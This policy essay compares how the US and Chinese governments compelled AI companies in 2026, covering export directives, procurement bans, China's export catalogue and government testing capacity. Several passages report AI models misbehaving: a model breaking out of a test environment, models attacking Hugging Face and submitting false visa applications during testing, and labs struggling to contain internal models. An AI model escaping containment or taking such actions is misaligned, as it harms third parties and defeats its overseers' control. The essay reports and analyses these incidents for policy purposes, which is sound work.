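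Anthropic objected that the order did not follow a fair and transparent process set by law. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation and supports strong government powers over AI, agreed and warned that such decisions needed protection from "impulse and political favoritism." His criticism is harder to dismiss than Anthropic's because his group had no product to protect.

### GPT-5.6

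Fable was still offline when OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The request was better steering than the export directive in one important respect, because officials intervened before the public had the model. No hospital or software company lost a tool it depended on, and OpenAI could plan the launch around the delay. In Collingridge's terms, officials acted while the decision was still easy to change. But the process was no more transparent, and OpenAI had no order to challenge in court because it had agreed to the delay. An informal request can therefore disrupt a company less but be harder for outsiders to check.

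### New terms for military suppliers

In June Trump also signed a national security memorandum that turned the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic into general policy. According to the White House, agencies must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system the military depends on. They must also buy from several suppliers. The memorandum replaces a Biden-era policy that the administration blamed for dependence on a single supplier.

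A supplier can now learn this requirement before it signs a contract, which Anthropic could not do in 2025. Having several suppliers may help even more. If the Pentagon can switch to another model in a week, it has less reason to threaten a company that refuses its terms, and the company has less power over military operations.

The rule on modification could delay urgent repairs. If a developer discovered that a model it had delivered sometimes invents enemy positions, it would have to get approval before repairing the system, so the military would need officials who could judge the repair quickly. Because the rule concerns systems already in use, it also does not clearly settle what a company may train a model to refuse before delivery, which was the issue that decided the FASCSA case.

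The White House promises that national security agencies will not use AI for "unlawful surveillance" of Americans. This does not resolve the original disagreement, because Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law allows. The memorandum orders Hegseth to issue an updated directive on autonomy in weapons, so the Pentagon will write the rule that several of its suppliers' limits depend on.

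### Powers in reserve

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act lets the president make companies accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other work. A president could use it to give the government priority access to a developer's computing power, or to a model the developer already sells.

Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits would have been much harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may turn down an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were regular terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them would be a new product. The Pentagon might have replied that it wanted the same model under a contract without the limits. The Pentagon's argument is plausible for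 the contract terms, but weak for refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model.

The act may be more useful for learning what companies are doing. In 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to order developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests, but Trump later revoked the order. A president could restore that requirement without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

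Emergency economic powers are broader in some ways. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. A president could use this power to cut a developer off from foreign investors or customers, but could not easily use it against an American company that trains a model in the United States for American users. The act also exempts personal communications and informational materials, which helped TikTok and its users defeat the first Trump administration's ban in court in 2020. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorize tariffs, so judges would probably be skeptical of a president who tried to use it to license AI.

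FASCSA also allows a broader ban than the one on Claude, which covers only the Pentagon and its contractors. An interagency council can recommend that officials exclude a supplier from civilian and intelligence agencies too. After the September ruling, this may be the easiest of the unused powers to apply to an American developer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government can now use the law against any domestic company whose restrictions conflict with government needs.

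None of these powers is well suited to dealing with a dangerous model. Congress wrote them for factories, foreign enemies and compromised equipment, so officials who use them against an AI company must first describe the danger in one of those terms.

### Could another company have predicted it?

Washington withdrew Fable three days after it went on sale, so a developer that studied the June directive would have learned that government approval gives little protection. The directive left unclear which kinds of weakness lead to a recall, how serious they must be, and whether the same flaw in a competitor's model would be treated the same way. A developer could reasonably have concluded that good relations with the White House mattered as much as good safeguards.

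The Pentagon dispute may have taught companies a worse lesson. In an October brief, 17 former national security officials argued that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They overstate this a little, because the Pentagon accepted the limits OpenAI kept in its contract. But the appeals court treated the refusals trained into Claude as the security risk. A company is now legally safer if it writes a limit into its contract and leaves the model able to break it than if it builds the limit into the model.

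Officials could have avoided much of this without acting more slowly. In June they could have given Anthropic written reasons with the letter, ordered it to suspend the affected feature for all users instead of suspending both models for foreigners, and applied the same test to rival models the following week. In February they could have let the contract end. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would require written findings before any lasting restriction, but the administration could have put its concerns in writing without a new law.

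## How far Beijing can make its AI companies comply

A Chinese company needs approval from the internet regulator before it opens a chatbot to the public. American officials have no such power over OpenAI or Anthropic, so in June Washington had to stretch an export law to take Fable offline. Chinese officials can also sit on companies' boards, keep founders from leaving the country, and cancel a sale to a foreign buyer after the buyer has paid. But they designed these powers to control information, money and trade, so the powers may work less well against a dangerous model.

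### Approval before a service opens

The security assessment in the 2023 rules on generative AI works like a license, although officials call it filing. A company sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and must wait for the agency to accept them. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, nearly all about the content of a model's answers, such as calls for subversion, discrimination and leaks of personal data. Companies must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test for these risks.

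Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but offered it only to invited users. It opened the service to everyone on August 31, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) cleared the first group of chatbots. By the end of 2024, CAC had cleared 302 services.

CAC can therefore examine a service before the Chinese public uses it and can refuse to allow it. Neither of the main bills in Congress guarantees both powers. But CAC's authority covers only services for the public in mainland China. In July 2026 Huang and Li of the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were considering a stricter review. A company whose model was found to contain sensitive technology might have to delay its release or block foreign users. The talks were at an early stage.

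### Board seats and party committees

In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1 percent of a subsidiary of Weibo, the social media company. This stake, known as a golden share, lets the investor appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some decisions about content and fundraising. The state has a similar stake in ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and the board seat that came with it went to an official from the internet regulator. No public record shows either director blocking a decision, although managers may drop plans that they expect a director to oppose. It is unclear whether the state's 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek carries any such rights.

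Party committees are much more common. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever at least three members work, and the law requires companies to accommodate one. In a private company the committee has no formal vote on strategy, so its influence depends on what else officials can do to the company. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app over vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized the next day and promised to strengthen the Party's role in the company and expand its content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. He made these promises because regulators had the power to close the app, and the party committee then helped the company carry them out.

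### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

Officials used their powers over internet companies most aggressively between 2020 and 2022. In November 2020 they stopped the $34 billion stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized financial regulators in a speech. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. Alibaba publicly accepted the fine and did not appeal.

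The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on June 30, 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) opened a security review, and within the week it had ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. New customers could not sign up again until January 2023.

The campaign left little doubt that Beijing can make its richest companies obey. But Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, and Alibaba's shares fell by about 80 percent in two years. Covid lockdowns and American threats to delist Chinese companies caused some of that loss. The campaign also drove away private investors. By spring 2022 the leadership was promising to support internet companies, and in February 2025 Xi invited Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng to a meeting of business leaders.

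Officials who remember those losses have reason to be more careful with AI companies. They may also have concluded that companies comply quickly after one or two famous ones suffer.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Xiao Hong founded its developer, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. According to Caixin Global (2026), the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in April 2025 that valued the company at $500 million, and the company moved to Singapore that July under pressure from the United States. It laid off staff in China as part of the move. By December it had $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion.

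Meta completed its purchase of Manus on December 29, before Beijing had objected. In January the NDRC, China's planning agency, opened a security review over possible data transfers and foreign ownership of services in China, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In March officials barred Manus co-founders Xiao and Ji Yichao from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). Before Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the deal, the two sides discussed concessions, including the founders' departure.

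On April 27 the NDRC's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The statement was one line long and did not name Meta (OPB, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Zhou writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI under the review rules that took effect in 2021. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" (MLex, *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns*, 2026).

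Unwinding the deal was difficult because Meta had built Manus's technology into its products and investors such as Benchmark had received their money. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* reports that Beijing gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. In June some early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that on August 11 Manus told some users it would delete everything they had created since December 29.

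TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by early September the founders were running Manus as an independent company again. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Manus's ownership was still unsettled and that Tencent was in talks that could make Tencent its largest shareholder.

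Beijing got even a Singapore company, Manus, and its American buyer, Meta, to reverse a finished deal. The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a legal entity, perhaps to show that moving a company's registration abroad would not put it out of reach. Officials also had practical leverage. They could keep two founders in China, several of the investors do business there, and Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, although its social networks are blocked there. Nobody has shown which of these pressures mattered most to Meta.

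The case is a less impressive example of steering. Officials did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore, and they began the review only after Meta owned the company. They then took four months to decide and published no reasons. Even if Meta deleted Manus's code and data, Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned from working with them for months.

### Holding companies move onshore

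After the Manus case, China's securities regulator signaled that companies with offshore parents could find it harder to get approval for a stock market listing. By May 2026, Moonshot was talking to lawyers about moving its parent to China and StepFun, another developer, had started to dissolve its foreign structure, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. The process takes six to 12 months and can make it harder to raise money from foreigners.

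The regulator did not have to order anyone to move, because a company that wants to list has to heed its signals. Once a parent company is in China, officials can supervise its shareholders directly. Moonshot was valued at $18 billion in its latest funding round, so it could probably manage without some foreign investors. A young company with no product might find that much harder, and its founders may decide to start abroad. Beijing would then lose some new companies while gaining control over established ones.

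### The October export catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. Officials can use it to intervene in a single deal. In 2020 the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, and Beijing responded by adding algorithms to the list. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's consent to sell TikTok's video recommendation system, as well as a buyer Washington would accept.

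On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a license for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

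Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the banned items in English. They include AI systems that write malicious code, adapt it to avoid detection, and can attack critical infrastructure or defense systems. Companies also could not export large models trained on "core data," the government's most sensitive data category, or high-performance agents for settings such as military and core government systems. They would need a license to export items such as design technologies for some AI chips and the software that connects clusters of more than 10,000 AI accelerators.

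A large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, would need a license if the model met any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same order of computing as in the FRONTIER Act.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as examples of models with that many parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, so the rule could soon apply to most of its flagship models.

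How a foreign customer gets access to a model matters as much as the model's size. A company in Germany that sends questions to a model in Beijing gets answers, while one that downloads the weights can run and modify the model without the developer. The ministry treats these cases differently in its explanation, which ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
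|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface (API) | No export license |
| Small version that runs on a phone or computer | No export license |
| Developer publishes the weights | License, with automatic approval available |
| Developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | License, with automatic approval available |
| Foreign customer receives private weights to run itself | License |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

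The catalogue was still a draft in early December. Comments closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on December 3, describes the changes as proposals. The last full revision took about a year. *因时而变* (2024), by 段, 鲁 and colleagues, lawyers at Han Kun, explains that officials narrowed some of the new entries after hearing from industry and cut the list from 164 items to 134.

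One part took effect immediately, on October 16. Companies must now register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user, or let a foreigner take control of its owner, and they must name the recipient and the intended use. The requirement also covers deals already under way.

On October 22 an account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another developer, had completed registration and the procedures for publishing models and licensing them abroad (*DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, The Business Times, 2026). The two companies did not immediately comment, and Stan wrote in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) that her outlet had not verified the claim. Foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models (*China won’t stop its AI from going global*,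 2026), so the clearance mainly reassured customers that new versions would keep coming. If officials cleared both companies within six days, they either already knew the models well or did not examine them closely.

### What Beijing cannot take back

The draft exempts published models partly because officials cannot recall them, even by shutting down the developer. Officials can control only the next release, but that power is still valuable because a model may be out of date within a year.

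Officials also need the companies' help to decide what to control. Huang and Li reported that they had consulted companies and researchers to find out where China had a technical lead. The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Exporters must also judge for themselves whether the registration rule applies to them. A company could use this role to argue for thresholds just above its own models. No public evidence shows that one did, but the exemption for online access benefits the companies, because they can keep selling that access to foreigners without a license.

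Strict rules could drive away foreign customers, including the American businesses that use Chinese models to save money. People in the industry told Huang and Li that tighter control might alienate users and slow adoption abroad. This is a forecast, and online access would stay open. But online access would not help a bank that downloads a model to avoid sending its data to China. Such customers need to know they can get the next version, and a license that officials can refuse makes that less certain.

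### Whether Beijing is choosing to hold back

*No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 opinion column in the Straits Times, takes a different view of these gaps. It argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, but is not doing so now. On this view, the exemptions show that officials want Chinese models to spread, and officials could remove them whenever their priorities changed.

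The campaign against Alibaba and Didi showed that China's leaders will accept enormous losses when they think a goal is important enough, and the Manus order showed that they will frighten foreign investors too. The draft would also give them a convenient way to change policy. Developers would need a license to publish a model above the thresholds, even if approval is automatic at first. Officials could then stop the next Kimi release by withdrawing the automatic approval.

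Closing China's best models would be a hard decision for Beijing. Many of the users who help improve them would move to whichever open models remained, and they might not return when the policy changed. Beijing can probably stop any particular release, but it would lose more each time, and it cannot do so often while also asking the world to rely on Chinese AI.

### Has Beijing stopped a model for safety reasons?

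No public record shows Beijing using any of these powers to stop a model because it might cause a severe accident. The Manus case concerned ownership and technology, and pre-release reviews mainly concern content. Chinese officials often give instructions privately, so they may have stopped a model without the public learning of it.

The closest evidence comes from November, when Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the hacking abilities of new models. Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. These changes followed the proposed ban on exporting AI that can attack critical infrastructure. Companies may have known the proposal was coming,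 because officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year.

The companies had other reasons to be careful. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the model in August, two months before the draft appeared. Alibaba may also earn more from a model that customers can reach only through its service. The draft probably contributed to these decisions, but no company was known to be acting under an order.

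The commerce ministry does give safety as a reason for the controls, which its spokesperson said would help ensure AI "remains under human control," according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. An export ban is poorly suited to that goal. It would keep an AI system that writes malicious code from foreign buyers, but would not by itself stop a Chinese company from building one or using it at home. Nor would the catalogue apply if a model escaped its developer's control inside China.

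### Compared with Washington

Neither government had a law written for the most capable AI models when it used compulsion in 2026. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026), but Beijing meanwhile relied on general rules about trade, investment and online services. Those rules give officials wide discretion. MOFCOM's *中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录* (2023) lets them ban a technology export to protect national security, the public interest or public morals. The Pentagon had to find a law whose wording applied to Anthropic, and a judge rejected one of its two attempts.

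The two countries differ most when a company objects to an order. China's Foreign Investment Law makes a security review decision final, so Meta and Manus could not contest the order in court. American judges also cannot overturn a president's decision to block a foreign purchase. But in 2014 an appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had to give up wind farms near a Navy site, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. Anthropic got a full hearing over its military designations and won part of its case while still selling to other customers. It would have had much more trouble fighting the June export directive.

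Beijing acted more predictably in October than Washington did in June. It published a draft with specific numbers, asked for comments and explained which services were exempt, while Washington gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice and no written reasons. A Chinese developer can check its model's parameter count against the draft, whereas the threshold in Trump's testing order is secret. Some of the draft is still hard to apply. A company cannot know months ahead whether its model will rank in the top ten, and Akin writes that the range of activities companies must register is unsettled. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the July 2025 catalogue did not explain how officials review applications for restricted exports.

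Nobody could have predicted Beijing's decision on Meta's purchase of Manus from a published rule. Manus's founders had moved the company to Singapore, and Meta believed the purchase was legal. In the United States, Anthropic at least knew before the Pentagon's deadline what it would have to give up to avoid a ban.

Washington has made a company withdraw a model because of a suspected weakness in its safeguards, which Beijing has not done in public. Chinese officials could probably enforce such an order more easily, since they can already suspend a public service and the company would be unlikely to sue. But they would still need to discover the danger before the developer published the weights.

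## Do officials know enough and act fast enough?

Officials recalled Fable 5 three days after its launch, even though the government had already tested and approved it. To steer the transition, a government needs staff who understand the models and whose findings reach decision-makers before they decide. The US government has some very good testers, but they had little influence on its biggest AI decisions of 2026.

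### The American testing office

CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has very little money and few staff. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund brings that to about $15 million. Anthropic will spend that much every two hours on purchases and leases over the coming year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Britain's equivalent has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people.

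CAISI's staff had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Transformer reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

The office has had much more trouble keeping a director. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and removed him after four days. The Commerce Department said only that it had picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him because it realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST has been acting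 director since.

Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, and nobody in government or at the companies has to act on its findings. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export directive, but that its results had little effect on the outcome. The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to the White House could give the testers more influence, but could also make it harder for them to report bad news about a company the president likes.

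A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the office will need closer to $100 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. A statute would protect the office from being quietly abolished, but a president could still ignore its advice.

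The government knows more about hacking than CAISI's size suggests. Trump's June order gave CAISI no role and relied instead on the NSA, which has far more staff and long experience of breaking into computers. But the NSA is not the obvious agency to judge whether a model can help design a virus or speed up AI research. Knowledge also spreads slowly between agencies. According to IFP, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

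### Deadlines and the task force

Federal agencies missed a March 11 deadline for three AI tasks that Trump had assigned in December 2025. The Federal Trade Commission was supposed to explain how consumer law applies to AI models, and the Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state AI laws and tie broadband funding to them. More than a month after the deadline, the agencies had not finished or announced any of the three, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*.

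None of those tasks involved testing models, so they are weak evidence about safety work. The administration also finished the June order's review framework roughly on time. But that framework was voluntary and secret, so officials mainly had to agree among themselves. The overdue documents had to withstand legal challenges, as would binding safety rules. Officials may therefore be much slower to write a rule than to arrange a test.

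Officials can move very quickly in a crisis. After the export directive, U.S. officials held scores of meetings and brought in far more agencies than anyone would expect for one technical problem, according to a source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The two sides reached a solution in about 18 days. But the same officials could not do this for every new model. Transformer also describes the decisions as a contest for influence among the president's advisers.

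The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to bring more order to this. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Hindustan Times reports that Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members, and that David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

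The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the 120 days run from its announcement on October 4, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The task force will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches. The White House may extend its work or hand it to another body, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

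The task force's four leaders are powerful, so it could fix the problem that nobody has to listen to the testers. Kupor could help with hiring in particular. But none of the four made a career in AI research, and the quality of their report will depend on their technical staff.

### What Britain gets for its money

Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 employees and £360 million ($480 million) of government backing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its annual budget is roughly six to eight times CAISI's, depending on whether the loan is included. The institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos in April. It published its findings six days after the announcement. Its testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they examined, and took about six hours to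 get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately, but the difference is still embarrassing for the US government, since both companies are American.

Higher pay does not explain it. Apart from its senior leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), almost exactly the figure IFP uses for CAISI's technical staff, which is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. AI companies pay some people millions, so both governments have to recruit people who will accept much less for a few years. Britain has created many more positions for them and has been more relaxed about their ties to AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early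 investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The White House could have handled Burns's possible conflict of interest similarly.

Funding alone does not give the institute power over the companies, and they do not tell it how they train their models. It can find a weakness in days, but the company decides whether to fix it.

### China's reviewers

China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab, so it doesn't have one large team of government testers. In July 2025, the Shanghai lab published an assessment of severe risks in leading models, covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. But the lab also develops its own models, so it is less independent of the industry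 than CAISI is.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has much more authority and handles many more products. Up to the end of 2024, it cleared an average of about 19 services a month, partly because companies assess themselves. These assessments mainly check for forbidden content, so a regulator can become very efficient at clearing services without learning whether a model could attack a power grid.

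The Chinese government has not published staff or budget figures for this work that can be fairly compared with CAISI's. Its commerce ministry showed in October that it could write detailed technical thresholds with help from the companies. Chinese officials have more power to demand information than American ones, but it is unclear whether they have enough specialists to use it.

### Models that stay inside the company

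Review before release begins too late for some of the most important risks. A developer may use a new model internally for months, to write code and run experiments, before offering it to anyone else. During testing, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's submitted false visa applications. A government that examined only finished products 30 days before launch could have missed both incidents.

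On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. Some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only, in which case a review before release might never happen.

METR had unusually good access to this hidden work, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 staff. It found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in pace, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. About 80 percent of the acceleration probably came from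 using AI in the research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power.

METR's estimate may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But it was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 because METR could include models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Anyone who looked only at public models would have underestimated the change.

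Anthropic's own reports were not a good substitute. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the best evidence from a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

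Sharing the evidence could help other developers speed up, which is a good reason to keep it from competitors, but not from officials with security clearances. Congress could subpoena the full report, as thezvi recommends, and a president could require regular reports under the Defense Production Act. The companies know far more than the government about their unreleased models, partly because the government has not insisted on finding out.

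### What changes during a review

One test of AI research skill gives a rough idea of how much can change while officials deliberate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. A model counted as twice as efficient as an expert if it reached the same score with half as much time on an AI chip. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task.

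Among the leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate continues, it will grow by a factor of 2^(d/91) in *d* days. The table compares this with the quality of the models' final results, which doubled only every 14.6 months.

| Time | What takes that long | Growth in efficiency | Range, given the uncertainty in the trend | Growth in final score |
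|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Longest early access under the June order | 1.26 times | 1.15 to 1.5 times | 1.05 times |
| 90 days | Early access in a draft of that order | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 120 days | The Super Intelligence Force's report | 2.5 times | 1.7 to 5 times | 1.2 times |

Despite these numbers, the results of a 30-day review still apply to the tested model when the review ends, because the model's weights stay the same during testing. People may later find ways to improve its performance, but usually not by enough to make careful testing pointless. When Jaffe and Sherburn gave an older model more reasoning time between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent, though the increase could have been due to chance.

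The numbers matter more for a general policy. Suppose the task force recommends in February that companies report any model above the level of October's best model. By then several models may have passed that level, and officials could receive more reports than they can handle. A duty to report every serious incident would not become outdated as models improve.

The test also measures only one ingredient of AI research, not danger as a whole. Each task ran on a single chip and had a clear score, and none of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea. The faster trend is based on less than a year of models. It is good evidence that this ingredient is improving quickly, but it cannot show that the risk of a disaster doubles every three months or that 120 days is too long a study period.

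### Why officials might catch up

Governments have hired quickly when they thought they had to. In May 2020 the first Trump administration put Moncef Slaoui in charge of speeding up Covid vaccines, and he left Moderna's board to take the job. Regulators authorized Moderna's vaccine seven months later. Britain built its AI institute from nothing in under three years. CAISI could plausibly triple in size within a year if Congress paid for it and the White House accepted applicants from AI companies.

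Officials can also use AI. In the TasteVal experiments, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by a human expert cost $9,123. A small office could therefore run many more tests than its staff could design alone. It would still need people to check the work, because Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The companies would also have better models, but officials do not need to match everything a company can do just to find out whether a model can hack into a bank.

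The optimists' best examples are banks and nuclear plants, which governments supervise but don't run. Clayton has cited the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had about 2,800 employees in 2024 and kept at least two inspectors at each plant. Industry fees covered most of its cost, and AI companies could easily afford similar fees.

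A reactor changes very little from one year to the next, however, so an inspector's knowledge stays current much longer than a model tester's. Bank supervision is a closer comparison. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had not yet fixed the problems behind 31 warnings from Federal Reserve examiners. The examiners had plenty of access and knew about many of the bank's weaknesses, but they did not force it to act in time. A much larger CAISI could fail the same way if it had to wait for the president's advisers to agree.

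### What would settle the question

The most useful staffing figure would be the number of people in government, including at the NSA, who have recently trained or tested frontier models. Thirty might be enough to check a few companies for a few specific dangers, but probably not to follow the companies' research continuously. It would also help to know whether the next permanent director of CAISI stays for at least a year.

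U.S. officials could say whether they have read METR's full report and whether they can test a model while a company is still using it only internally. If the answer to both is yes, the gap in their access is much smaller than the public evidence suggests. For China, the equivalent question is whether anyone outside the company tests a model for hacking and biological risks before the company publishes the weights.

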